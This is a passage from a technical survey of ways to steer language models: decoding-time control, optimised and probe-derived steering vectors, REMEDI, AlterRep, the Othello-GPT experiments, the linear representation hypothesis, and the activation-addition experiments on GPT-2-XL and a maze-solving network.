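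Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained only the input embeddings of the added positions and let the frozen layers compute the rest. On a set of language-understanding tasks, this matched fine-tuning the whole model at 11 billion weights but did worse at smaller sizes.

Both methods need training data for each task because the helpful values aren't known in advance, and gradient descent can only find them by comparing the model's output with correct examples. Li and Liang used between 22,000 and 82,000 examples to teach GPT-2 to turn a data table into a sentence, and Lester and colleagues trained each prompt for 30,000 steps. The trained values work only for that task. Wang and Sha (2024), in *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting*, object that such prefixes are fixed once trained, so each new use needs a new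 prefix.

The trained vectors are also hard to interpret. Lester and colleagues found that the words nearest to their vectors were often the answer labels used to initialize them, but they could make little other sense of the vectors.

### What a hidden shift can do that an output shift cannot

In principle, changing the output scores can reproduce any effect that activation steering has on visible text. If steering changes the next-token probabilities from p to p̃, adding log p̃(w) − log p(w) to the original score of each token w gives exactly the same p̃. But computing this shift requires running the steered model first, so the practical question is how much a simple shift achieves in the activations compared with the output scores.

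A vector added just before the final matrix, as in the rewriting method of Madaan and colleagues, only changes each token's score by a fixed amount, so adjusting the output scores directly could do the same. When the vector is added at an earlier layer, the remaining layers process it together with the context. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that, in steering generally, a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the hidden state and the computation that follows. One list of 1,600 numbers can thus shift the output differently at every position, whereas a fixed list of 50,000 output adjustments raises the scores of the same tokens everywhere.

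Dathathri and colleagues argued for shifting hidden activations partly because weighted decoding gave weak results, and Yang and Klein also got weak results from it. Yang and Klein's version added a constant to the scores of listed words. Its texts contained fewer held-out topic words than those of unmodified GPT-2 (0.14 per text against 0.22), and annotators rated their fluency at only 2.50.

But FUDGE also changes only the output, and it scored 0.59 on the same measure against PPLM's 0.48. The weakness of weighted decoding therefore seems to lie in looking no further than the next word. Output shifts can promote related words too. Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, add to each token's score

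λ · max(0, cos(γ(w), γ(k)))

where k is a chosen keyword, γ looks up a word embedding and λ is the strength. Words with embeddings similar to the keyword's get a boost, without any training or extra language model. The boost is the same in every context, though, so it doesn't depend on whether a related word fits the sentence.

The remaining argument for hidden shifts is that they can require less training. FUDGE and DExperts respond to context by running one or two additional models on the text, and those models have to be trained. This training can take little data and time. After three minutes of training on about 650 toxic comments with one graphics processor, DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi. A hidden shift can use what the frozen model has already learned, provided that the model's activations represent the property in a usable form. PPLM may have failed at rhyme because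 the activations did not represent it that way.

Output methods can steer a model without access to its internals. Liu and colleagues used DExperts to steer Ada, a smaller version of GPT-3, with only the 100 token probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned at each step. The share of prompts that led to a toxic text fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. Before adding the difference, DExperts can also discard tokens to which the base model gives low probability, which rules out implausible words.

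### Decoding-time control in 2025 and 2026

Decoding-time control did not disappear when vector addition became popular. *CoGate* (2026), which applies it to writing secure code, calls it a well-established paradigm. Much of the recent work goes by the name "inference-time alignment" and aims at human preferences instead of topic or sentiment. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule for methods that work token by token:

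score(w) = log π_ref(w | s) + r(s, w) times a weight

Here π_ref is the frozen model and r is a reward for the text so far with w added. FUDGE fits this rule with r = log P(a | s, w) and a weight of 1, and DExperts fits it with r = log(P⁺/P⁻) and a weight of α.

Proxy-tuning reuses the DExperts formula to apply the effect of training a small model to a larger one. The expert is the small model after training, and the anti-expert is the same model before training. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) added the difference between the outputs of two versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to those of Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained for chat. The combination consistently outperformed both Llama alone and the small trained model. *RAST* (2025) uses a similar difference to transfer reasoning learned through reinforcement learning.

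The approach also has weaknesses. *CoGate* points out that the difference between an expert and a base model measures how strongly the expert prefers a token, but not whether the expert is confident at that point. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) finds that steering only some tokens often works well, and that too much intervention can do harm.

Methods now move from controlling outputs to steering activations, and in the other direction. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) argues that a general-purpose guide model can override what a specialised model has learned about its field, and steers internal representations instead. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) still works on output scores, but notes that GeDi and DExperts need separately trained models and extra passes at every step. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*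 (2026) returns to gradients, using them to choose a few tokens to insert into the text, because methods that only select among a model's own samples are limited by the quality of those samples.

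## Steering vectors found by optimisation and by probes

PPLM and most of the methods that adjust output probabilities need extra computation for every token. Finding a useful vector once, storing it and adding it to the model's activations avoids most of this computation. Between 2019 and 2023, some researchers fitted such vectors by gradient descent, and others took them from probes.

### A vector for every sentence

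Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, looked for a vector that makes a frozen language model write a given sentence. They wanted to know whether an ordinary language model could, without further training, do the job of a sentence autoencoder's decoder, which is trained to reconstruct sentences from such vectors.

They used recurrent networks trained on news text, and added one vector z to the previous state h at every step, before the network combined it with the latest token x:

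h_t = f(h_{t−1} + z, x_t)

An optimiser adjusted the vector z to make the target sentence as probable as possible, while the network's weights stayed fixed. With a z of 4,096 entries, the same size as its state, the largest network reproduced on average at least 99% of the tokens in 100 sentences it had not seen in training. Long sentences were harder to reproduce because a network that got one word wrong rarely got the later ones right.

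Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, moved the experiment to the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, 12 layers and 768 entries in its residual stream. They called z a steering vector, and later work uses the same term. Their objective is

ẑ = argmax_z Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}, z)

Here x_1, x_2 and so on are the tokens of the target sentence, and p is the probability that GPT-2 gives the correct next token when z is part of its activations. The search for z goes as follows:

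1. Fill z with small random numbers.
2. Run GPT-2 on the target sentence, adding z at a chosen place.
3. Compute the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens.
4. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and leave the weights alone.
5. Move z a small step against the gradient, and return to step 2, for up to 500 rounds.

(The published pseudocode adds the gradient in step 5, which would make the sentence less likely. The objective requires subtracting it.)

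To recover the sentence, Subramani and colleagues gave GPT-2 only a start-of-text marker, added z, and took the most probable token at each step. They tried this on sentences of 5 to 128 words from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia. The table gives BLEU scores, where 100 is a perfect copy.

| Where z is added | At every position | At the first position only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 33.99 | not reported |
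| Attention output, layer 6 | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Feed-forward output, layer 7 | 100.0 | 99.25 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.72 |
| Output head, just before the final matrix | 6.72 | not reported |

Nearly every layer between the first and the last, not only layers 6 and 7, gave a BLEU above 95. The failure at the output head is expected, because a vector added there shifts the token scores in the same way at every position, while writing a particular sentence requires favouring different words at different positions. A vector added in the middle layers can work from the first position alone because attention lets every later position read the keys and values computed at the first.

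Subramani and colleagues also tried placing trained vectors before the input, as prompt-tuning does. One vector gave a BLEU score of 81.7, and 50 vectors reached only 98.5.

### Memorised text or a usable space?

Subramani and colleagues hypothesised that a model already contains the information needed to produce a target sentence. Recovering the sentence perfectly does not establish this, because the steering vector is large enough to store the whole sentence. They estimate that a vector of 768 entries at 16 bits each takes 1,536 bytes, while a text of 128 words takes about 896.

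They repeated the experiment with shuffled sentences and random tokens. Ordinary sentences were easiest to recover, followed by shuffled sentences and then random tokens, so the vectors rely at least partly on what GPT-2 has learned about language. Vectors with fewer entries also recovered sentences less accurately, with BLEU falling to 83.29 at 384 entries.

The vectors also tolerated small changes. For each of 64 sentences from books, Subramani and colleagues ran the search eight times from different random starts. In 63 cases, all eight vectors recovered the sentence perfectly. The average of several solutions to a non-linear problem need not be a solution, but the average of the eight vectors also recovered the sentences almost perfectly, with a BLEU of 99.4. This suggests that each sentence has a region of vectors that produce it. However, only 5 of 24 vectors drawn at random from a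 distribution fitted to 4,000 extracted ones produced full sentences.

They then tested whether arithmetic on these vectors could change the sentiment of restaurant reviews from Yelp. They extracted a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, averaged each group and subtracted. To turn a new negative sentence positive, they extracted its own vector and added a multiple of the difference:

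ẑ = z_sentence + λ(z̄_positive − z̄_negative)

The difference is an attribute vector, as in the earlier work on image generators and sentence autoencoders, but here gradient descent replaces the encoder and GPT-2 replaces the decoder. The method performed about as well as autoencoders built for the task, and stayed competitive with only 10 examples per class. Subramani and colleagues call it unsupervised, although it needs sentences sorted by sentiment.

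Small multiples of a steering vector often changed nothing. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and "bland" became "tasty" only at λ = 1.5. Larger multiples could damage the text. "The taste is excellent!" became repetitions of "taste is bitter" at λ = 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at λ = 2. Other outputs were fluent but lost the original subject, as when "I highly recommend this place!" became "I was very disappointed."

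The sentiment difference is a reusable vector, but it applies only to sentences that already have their own vectors, and extracting each of those takes a separate run of gradient descent. The method rewrites existing sentences, and Subramani and colleagues did not test whether the difference alone would change the tone of text that GPT-2 writes freely.

### REMEDI: learning to turn a description into a vector

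Running an optimiser for every new sentence is slow, so Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, trained one function that produces a vector for any new description. Their method, REMEDI, takes a description such as "plays the oboe" and changes the model's activations on a name so that the model continues the text as if the description were true. They released it in April 2023, a month before the first prompt-pair experiments on GPT-2.

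REMEDI works at one layer and on one token, the last token of the name:

h_new = h_entity + W·h_attr + b

Here h_entity is the activation vector on the name, and h_attr is the average activation vector over the words of the description. REMEDI trains only the matrix W and the vector b. In the steering formula, v is W·h_attr + b. It depends on the description but not on the name, so the same "plays the oboe" vector can be added to the activation on "John" or "Anita".

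Hernandez and colleagues considered a simpler method, training W and b as a probe that predicts from h_entity whether the attribute holds. They rejected it because information that a probe can find in the activations may not influence the text. REMEDI therefore trains W and b on the model's output. For the prompt "John went to work at" and the description "plays the oboe", training raises the probability of "the concert hall". Where the model already has a strong association, such as London Bridge with London, another loss term lowers the probability of the old answer. A KL penalty, like the one in PPLM, keeps the predictions between the name and the answer close to the original.

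In the first test, GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, was given a sentence from a person's biography and ranked 28 occupations for that person. It ranked the correct one first 55% of the time. When REMEDI computed a vector from that sentence and added it to GPT-J's representation of the person's name, accuracy rose to 71% with no loss of fluency. REMEDI had no extra information, so the gain came from GPT-J making better use of the sentence already in its prompt. When the prompt didn't include the biography, REMEDI raised accuracy from 5% to 66%.

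In the second test, Hernandez and colleagues replaced known facts with false ones from the CounterFact benchmark, such as that the footballer Megan Rapinoe plays tennis. They compared REMEDI with stating the new fact in the prompt, with ordinary fine-tuning, and with ROME, which edits the model's weights. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Method | Model prefers the new fact | Similar entities unaffected | Entity still described as before |
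|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 28.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 27.0 |

REMEDI scores perfectly on similar entities because it changes the activations on one name and nothing else. The last column shows that an edit can also change other facts about the same entity. When the description had the mathematician Leonhard Euler working in opera, GPT-J also gave his birthplace as Venice. Hernandez and colleagues point out that this shift reflects a real correlation, but it is a problem for a user who wants to change only one fact.

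### AlterRep: moving BERT's activations along probe directions

The probe route began with *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether BERT, a transformer that fills gaps in text, uses the boundaries of a relative clause when it picks a verb. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the relative clause is "the officers love", and the missing verb is "is" because it agrees with "the skater". A model that took the gap to be inside the clause would choose "are".

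Their method, AlterRep, has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Remove its direction from the activations, train another probe on what is left, and continue until there are eight directions at right angles to each other.
2. Take the activation vector h at the gap and compute its coordinate w·h along each direction w.
3. To make the gap look as if it were inside the clause, replace every coordinate by 4|w·h|. To make it look as if it were outside, replace every coordinate by −4|w·h|. Then run the remaining layers.

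A coordinate of −0.5 becomes 2 in the first case, which adds 2.5·w to the activations. AlterRep is thus vector addition with fixed directions and a coefficient that depends on the input. Unlike earlier edits, it needs no gradients once the probes are trained. Ravfogel and colleagues note that in 2018, a year before PPLM, Giulianelli's group changed a language model's behaviour by sending gradients from a probe back into it.

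In the standard 12-layer BERT, pushing the gap "inside" the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points. Pushing it "outside" lowered that probability, which started at only 8%, by at most 2 points. On the sentences that BERT got wrong before the edit, the reduction reached 16 points. Sentences without a relative clause showed no significant change, and random directions gave no consistent pattern, so it is unlikely that the edit had its effect simply by disrupting the model.

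The probes detected clause boundaries accurately in every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle ones, roughly layers 5 to 8. A direction that a probe can read therefore does not necessarily affect the output. Ravfogel and colleagues are cautious about interpreting the layers where the edits had no effect, because later non-linear steps might transform the edited activations in ways that a linear method misses.

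### Othello-GPT: from gradient steps to adding a direction

The clearest comparison between gradient edits and vector addition comes from a model that plays a board game. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of moves, with no board and no rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. (Kenneth Li, the first author, later led the work on *Inference-Time Intervention*.)

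Li and colleagues tested whether the model represents the board by training probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7%. They concluded that the representation was essentially non-linear.

They then changed it. To flip a disc from white to black, they took the activations at the latest move and stepped against the gradient of the probe's error on the new board B′:

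x′ = x − α ∂Loss(probe(x), B′)/∂x

One edit was not enough, because the next layer brings in information about the old board from unedited activations. So they edited the activations after layer 4, ran the next layer, edited again, and repeated this through the last layer.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions fitted the edited board. If N moves were legal on that board, they took the model's top N predictions and counted false positives and false negatives. Each wrong move counted twice because it also displaced a legal one. The average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, or about 6 wrong moves per 100 boards instead of 134. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model could not have memorised games that lead to these boards, so it must use its record of the board to choose moves.

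In March 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published a simpler account of the same model, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He reported that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Ownership is more useful than colour because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained on black's and white's turns together. Suppose the coordinate along some direction is +1 when a square holds the current player's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and a white disc gives the reverse, so both average to zero. No threshold on this coordinate separates black from white across all turns, although it separates them perfectly on any single turn. Nanda suggests that the non-linear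 probe may have succeeded by computing whose turn it was and combining that with whose disc was on the square.

To flip a disc, Nanda took the residual stream after layer 4, measured its coordinate along the direction m for that square, and reversed the sign, sometimes with a scale factor s:

x′ = x − (1 + s)(x·m)m

With s = 1 the coordinate changes sign. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the new board, with no gradient steps and an edit at only one layer. Nanda called this the weakest part of the work. It rested on a few examples, the scale needed adjusting, and one case worked better at layer 3. The newly legal moves also tended to get lower scores than moves that had been legal all along.

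In September 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to classify each square of an Othello board as "mine", "yours" or "empty" (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*). These probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares, while linear probes for black and white never passed 75%. The researchers then repeated the 2022 test, adding a fixed multiple of the probe direction to the residual stream at every layer.

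| | Li and colleagues | Nanda | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Non-linear: black, white, empty | Linear: mine, yours, empty | Linear: mine, yours, empty |
| Edit | Gradient steps, computed for each board | Reverse and scale one coordinate | Add a fixed direction |
| Layers edited | Layer 4 to the last | One layer | Every layer |
| Errors after flipping a disc | 0.12 | No benchmark | 0.10 |
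| Errors without an edit | 2.68 | No benchmark | 2.72 |

For flipped discs the two methods are about equal, at 6 and 5 wrong moves per 100 boards. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs by pushing a square towards "empty", and there vector addition did better, with 2 wrong moves per 100 boards against 11 for gradient edits. The saving in computation is smaller than it seems, since editing too few layers did not change the predictions, perhaps because later layers still read information from before the edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a study of smaller and larger versions of the model, replaces the original scheme with an edit at a single layer, and finds the directions effective at certain layers about halfway through.

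Nanda recounts that, before the linear result, the leading interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both the 2022 and the September 2023 papers, had expected a truly non-linear one.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Olah's prediction was an instance of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent properties of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the popularity of the phrase to a 2022 paper by Elhage's group. They count 5 papers that used the phrase up to that year and 612 by the end of 2025. Many of these papers use the hypothesis to justify a method, such as steering, without testing it. The idea is older than the phrase, and Nanda and colleagues credit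 it to Mikolov's work on word vectors.

The hypothesis combines two claims:

- The reading claim is that some direction w exists for which the coordinate w·h tells whether the input has the property.
- The use claim is that the model's later computation depends on a direction v, so adding c·v to h changes the output as if the property had changed.

A probe tests only whether a property can be read from a model's activations, whereas steering requires that changing the activations along some direction changes the property in the model's output. Even when both hold, the probe direction w and the steering vector v can differ. Suppose an activation has two entries, (s + n, n), where s is +1 or −1 according to the property and n is unrelated to it. The probe w = (1, −1) reads the property perfectly, because (s + n) − n = s. But adding w to the activation gives (s + n + 1, n − 1), which is the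 activation for a property value of s + 2 and an unrelated value of n − 1, so the edit changes both. The difference between the average activations for s = +1 and s = −1 is (2, 0), and adding it changes only the property.

Park, Choe and Veitch proved that the reading and use directions can be unified by measuring angles and lengths with what they call the causal inner product. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof applies to a model whose next-token scores are products of h with each token's output vector. This is true only when h comes from the last layer, and most steering happens earlier.

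The experiments above support the two claims unequally. AlterRep supports the reading claim in all of BERT's layers and the use claim in the middle ones. Li and colleagues showed that Othello-GPT uses its record of the board, but not that the record consists of directions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that it does, using the same vectors to read the board and to change it. Optimised vectors give evidence only about use, and that evidence is less direct, because gradient descent finds whatever changes the output, and the result need not lie along a direction that the model relies on in ordinary text. REMEDI gives some evidence on this point, because Hernandez and colleagues also used its vectors as probes to predict when GPT-J would get a fact wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the vectors scored 0.26, slightly better than a probe trained on true facts (0.21) but far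 below a classifier trained directly on the model's errors (0.93).

Othello-GPT is also an easy case. Nanda warns that it is probably larger than its task requires, whereas a language model always has more to represent than it has room for.

### What researchers have found since

Several results from 2026 show that a property can be readable from a model's activations without being controllable by steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied medical questions on which language models fail. Whether an answer is correct can be read from the activations, but adding a fixed vector does not correct the answers. Erasing the signal's direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model seems to use the direction, but in a way too entangled with the rest of the task for a fixed vector to help. *Representation Without Control* (2026)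 treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that properties become readable from a model's activations before edits along the reading direction affect its answers.

Steering can also succeed where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital, when added to its activations. It also applied the model's own final matrix to the intermediate activations to see whether the answer was already readable there. In a version of Llama, steering scored 0.88 on naming capitals, while reading scored 0.06. This way of reading requires the answer to be in the format of the output, so a trained probe might have found more.

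Not every property is a single direction. Lee and colleagues list findings that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that several models place numbers on a spiral when they add. These findings refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that all properties are directions, but not the weak version, that some are. Steering by addition fails on a circle because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. The seven steps around the week add up to zero, so averaging them to get a "next day" vector gives zero.

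The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is hard to refute, because failing to find a linear representation of one property is little evidence about others. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that anyone claiming linear representation should specify the model, layer, property and dataset. The choice of property matters because, in Othello-GPT, the same activations looked non-linear when researchers labelled pieces as black or white, but linear when they labelled them as mine or yours. The training data matters too. In GPT-J and OLMo, researchers found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive. Mikolov's 2013 word vectors showed the same pattern.

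## Activation addition on GPT-2: the method and the experiments

Fitting a steering vector by gradient descent takes many training steps, and deriving one from a probe requires labelled examples. In early 2023, a small team led by AI safety researcher Alex Turner tried to avoid both. They ran a network on two inputs that differed in one respect, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and used the difference to steer the network on other inputs. They first tested this on a maze-solving network, then published results for GPT-2-XL in May 2023.

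### The maze-solving agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million weights that moves a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Another group had trained it by reinforcement learning, always placing the cheese in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead.

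To get a "cheese vector", the team ran the network twice on the same maze, with the mouse on its starting square, and subtracted:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They took all 32,768 activations from a layer about halfway through the network. At the starting square, subtracting this vector restores the activations for a maze without cheese. The team subtracted the same vector wherever the mouse stood, although this wasn't guaranteed to give a sensible result at other squares. They tested it in 100 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the top right split. The median probability of stepping towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

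Adding the cheese vector, however, did almost nothing. Part of the reason may be that the vector encodes a location rather than a general attraction to cheese. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the same spot, and subtracting it often produced the same moves as removing the cheese. If the network already detects the cheese, a stronger signal may make no difference.

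Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when an open path leads into that corner. To make a second vector, Turner opened such a path in a maze, ran the network on the altered and original versions, and subtracted the original's activations from the altered version's. Adding this "top-right vector" sent the mouse to the corner more often, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away, which Turner could not explain. In one maze, the effect was slight at a coefficient of 0.5 and strong at 1. Raising the coefficient to 5 added little, and 20 scrambled the mouse's moves. The vector often worked in other mazes too, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

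The cheese vector also helped the team find individual activations that steer the mouse. The layer's activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, and Grietzer checked the channels that the vector changed. Mini and colleagues eventually found 11 channels whose positive values mark the cheese's position in the maze. Setting a single activation in one of these channels to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself redirected the mouse more effectively, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team had not found.

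Turner conjectured that the same subtraction would work on language models, and could change even properties as broad as niceness. Turner's estimated probability that such edits could quickly change what drives a language model's decisions fell from 60% to 35% on 4 March 2023, then rose to 65% five days later as results came in. Before publishing any language-model results, Turner asked readers to forecast which vectors the team would find. The candidates included "love", which worked, and "speaking French", which did not.

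### The method, step by step

Activation addition (ActAdd) applies the maze procedure to text:

1. Write two short prompts, one with the desired property and one with its opposite, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Split both into tokens and add spaces to the end of the shorter one until they have the same length. GPT-2 reads "Love" as one token and "Hate" as two, "H" and "ate", so "Love" gets one space.
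3. Run the model on each prompt and store the residual stream at every position, just before the chosen injection layer.
4. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, position by position.
5. Multiply the result by the coefficient c.
6. Run the user's prompt as far as the injection layer, add the result to the first few positions, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

If h_i is the residual stream of the user's prompt at position i, and h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the stored activations, step 6 is

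h_i → h_i + c(h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

for the positions that the pair covers. The other positions stay as they are. The "steering vector" is therefore a short list of vectors, one for each position. For "Love" and "Hate" there are two, with 1,600 entries each.

As a simplified example, suppose the residual stream has one entry at each position instead of 1,600, and the user's prompt is "I love dogs". The software puts a marker at the start of every text. A separate run on the word "wedding" gives −10 at the marker and 36 at the word. The marker's value is also −10 in the user's prompt, because attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones.

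| Residual stream before layer 6 | Start marker | I | love | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love dogs", unsteered | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| With "wedding" added, c = 1 | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |
| With "wedding" added, c = 2 | −30 | 92 | 35 | 5 |
| With "wedding" minus a space added, c = 1 | −10 | 50 | 35 | 5 |

The last row uses an assumed value of 6 for a space, so the difference at that position is 36 − 6 = 30. At the marker the difference is −10 − (−10) = 0, so a pair of prompts never changes the first position.

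The vector doesn't directly change the activations on "love" and "dogs", but from layer 6 on, attention carries its effect to them and to the words the model generates.

The method uses the same vector for every user prompt, and the only extra computation is one run on each text of the pair. Turner and colleagues timed the method on models of up to 2.7 billion weights and found that the extra time stayed level or shrank as a share of an ordinary run as the models grew.

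The second prompt matters a great deal. When the team added "Love" alone at layer 6 with a coefficient of 10, the continuation of "I hate you because" was still not loving. This is probably because the activations on any word share a large component with those on other text. Multiplying a word's activations by ten also multiplies that component, and subtracting the activations of a second prompt cancels most of it. The second prompt need not be an opposite, and for some topics, including weddings, spaces were enough.

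As with the single word pairs in the analogy tests, the difference between the two prompts' activations also reflects whatever else distinguishes the prompts. ActAdd does not average over many prompt pairs to reduce this effect, as other groups did later in 2023.

### The examples and how the team chose them

Turner and colleagues found most of their vectors within minutes by trying prompt pairs and settings and reading the output. They usually searched injection layers 6 to 24 and coefficients 3 to 20. The table lists some of the vectors that worked on GPT-2-XL.

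| First prompt | Second prompt | Layer | c | Effect on the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | Hate | 6 | 5 | "I hate you because" leads to praise |
| Intent to praise | Intent to hurt | 6 | 15 | A death threat turns into a compliment on someone's acting |
| Dragons live in Berkeley | People live in Berkeley | 15 | 4 | A new resident of Berkeley describes a dragon collection |
| I talk about weddings constantly | I do not talk about weddings constantly | 20 | 4 | A conversation with a friend turns to weddings |
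| Anger | Calm | 20 | 10 | "I think you're" leads to insults |
| Bush did 9/11 because | Spaces | 23 | 1 | Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | The Eiffel Tower is in France | 24 | 10 | Visitors to the tower flock to the Vatican |

More abstract changes, such as the conspiracy theory, worked better at later layers.

For each demonstration, the team generated three pairs of steered and unsteered continuations and printed the pair they found most striking. For the example that opens the May 2023 write-up, in which the speaker wants to be with someone "forever", they chose from 30 because they wanted a strong change in sentiment without swearing. They also left out one of twelve vectors because its first three results were unimpressive.

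Selecting examples this way can hide a low success rate. If only one steered continuation in ten were striking, the best of three would be striking 27% of the time and the best of 30 would be 96% of the time. The team disclosed the selection and published the full sets of three so readers could check. To test whether the results depended on how they sampled words, they had a colleague who did not know their sampling settings choose the best settings for the unmodified model. The examples still worked with those settings.

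The examples show that adding the difference between two prompts' activations can steer GPT-2-XL, but not how often it does so or how much damage it causes. The team tested those separately.

### Effects on wedding text and on everything else

Measuring perplexity on existing text avoids the selection problem, because nobody has to pick an output. The team asked GPT-4 for one text on recent trends in the wedding industry and another on recent trends in shipping, and split both into sentences. For each sentence, they divided GPT-2-XL's perplexity with steering by its perplexity without steering, so a ratio below 1 means that the steered model predicts the sentence better. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "weddings" and for a space. They tried adding it before each of the 48 layers, with a coefficient of 1.

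The vector's effect depended on the layer where it was injected. Before about layer 9, it made the model worse at predicting the sentences on shipping. At layers 10 to 17, it improved predictions for the sentences on weddings without affecting those for shipping. At late layers, it had little effect on either. Results for texts about Macedonia and about vegan banana bread followed the same pattern as those for shipping.

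At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to harm the model. Most of the vectors in the table above had larger coefficients, and the team acknowledged that some of their demonstrations probably degraded GPT-2-XL.

After the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a", the steered model's most probable next word was "wedding". It contributed more than 30 times as much to the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions as any other token. The next largest contribution came from "br", the start of "bridal".

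A vector for "worst" was less precise. It improved predictions most for negative reviews of a Las Vegas buffet, but also improved them for neutral and positive ones.

These perplexity tests leave out the positions where the vector is added. This is reasonable, since the model doesn't generate words from those positions in normal use, but the predictions there are poor and the figures describe only the rest of the text. When the team added a "wedding" vector at the end of "I went up to my friend and said", the most probable next words included "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer", which fit after "wedding" but not after "said". Adding the vector at the front of the prompt gave an average of 0.70 wedding-related words per continuation, compared with 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end. ActAdd uses the first positions because adding the vector at the end often made the text ungrammatical.

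### Random vectors and very large coefficients

To test whether the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector worked merely by disturbing the model, Turner and colleagues generated a random vector and scaled it to the same length at each position. At a coefficient of 1, the random vector made no visible difference. At 10, it changed the text in odd ways (GPT-2-XL began to call Shrek "she") but left it about as coherent as before. Over dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, yet only the anger vector made the text angry. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction and not only its size. In the maze network, by contrast, a random vector of similar size to the cheese vector made the moves incoherent.

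GPT-2-XL's tolerance is surprising because the vectors are large. The anger vector is about as long as the activation it is added to at a coefficient of 1, and about ten times as long at 10, the coefficient that worked. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward block, so roughly 10/11 of the next block's input at the positions where the vector was added comes from the vector.

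Rescaling also helps explain why the anger vector still gave fairly fluent text at a coefficient of 2,000. Raising the coefficient from 10 to 2,000 only increases the vector's share from 91% to 99.95%. However, the vector for talking constantly about weddings broke the model at 100, and the team could not say why. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that it changes more of the prompt's positions. The anger vector changes two positions in a prompt of more than a dozen words. The wedding vector changes six in a prompt of eight words, so a large coefficient overwrites most of what the user wrote.

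Length does not explain why some vectors fail, either. The difference between lower-case "anger" and "calm" had little effect on the text at a coefficient of 10, although it was about as long as the capitalised version.

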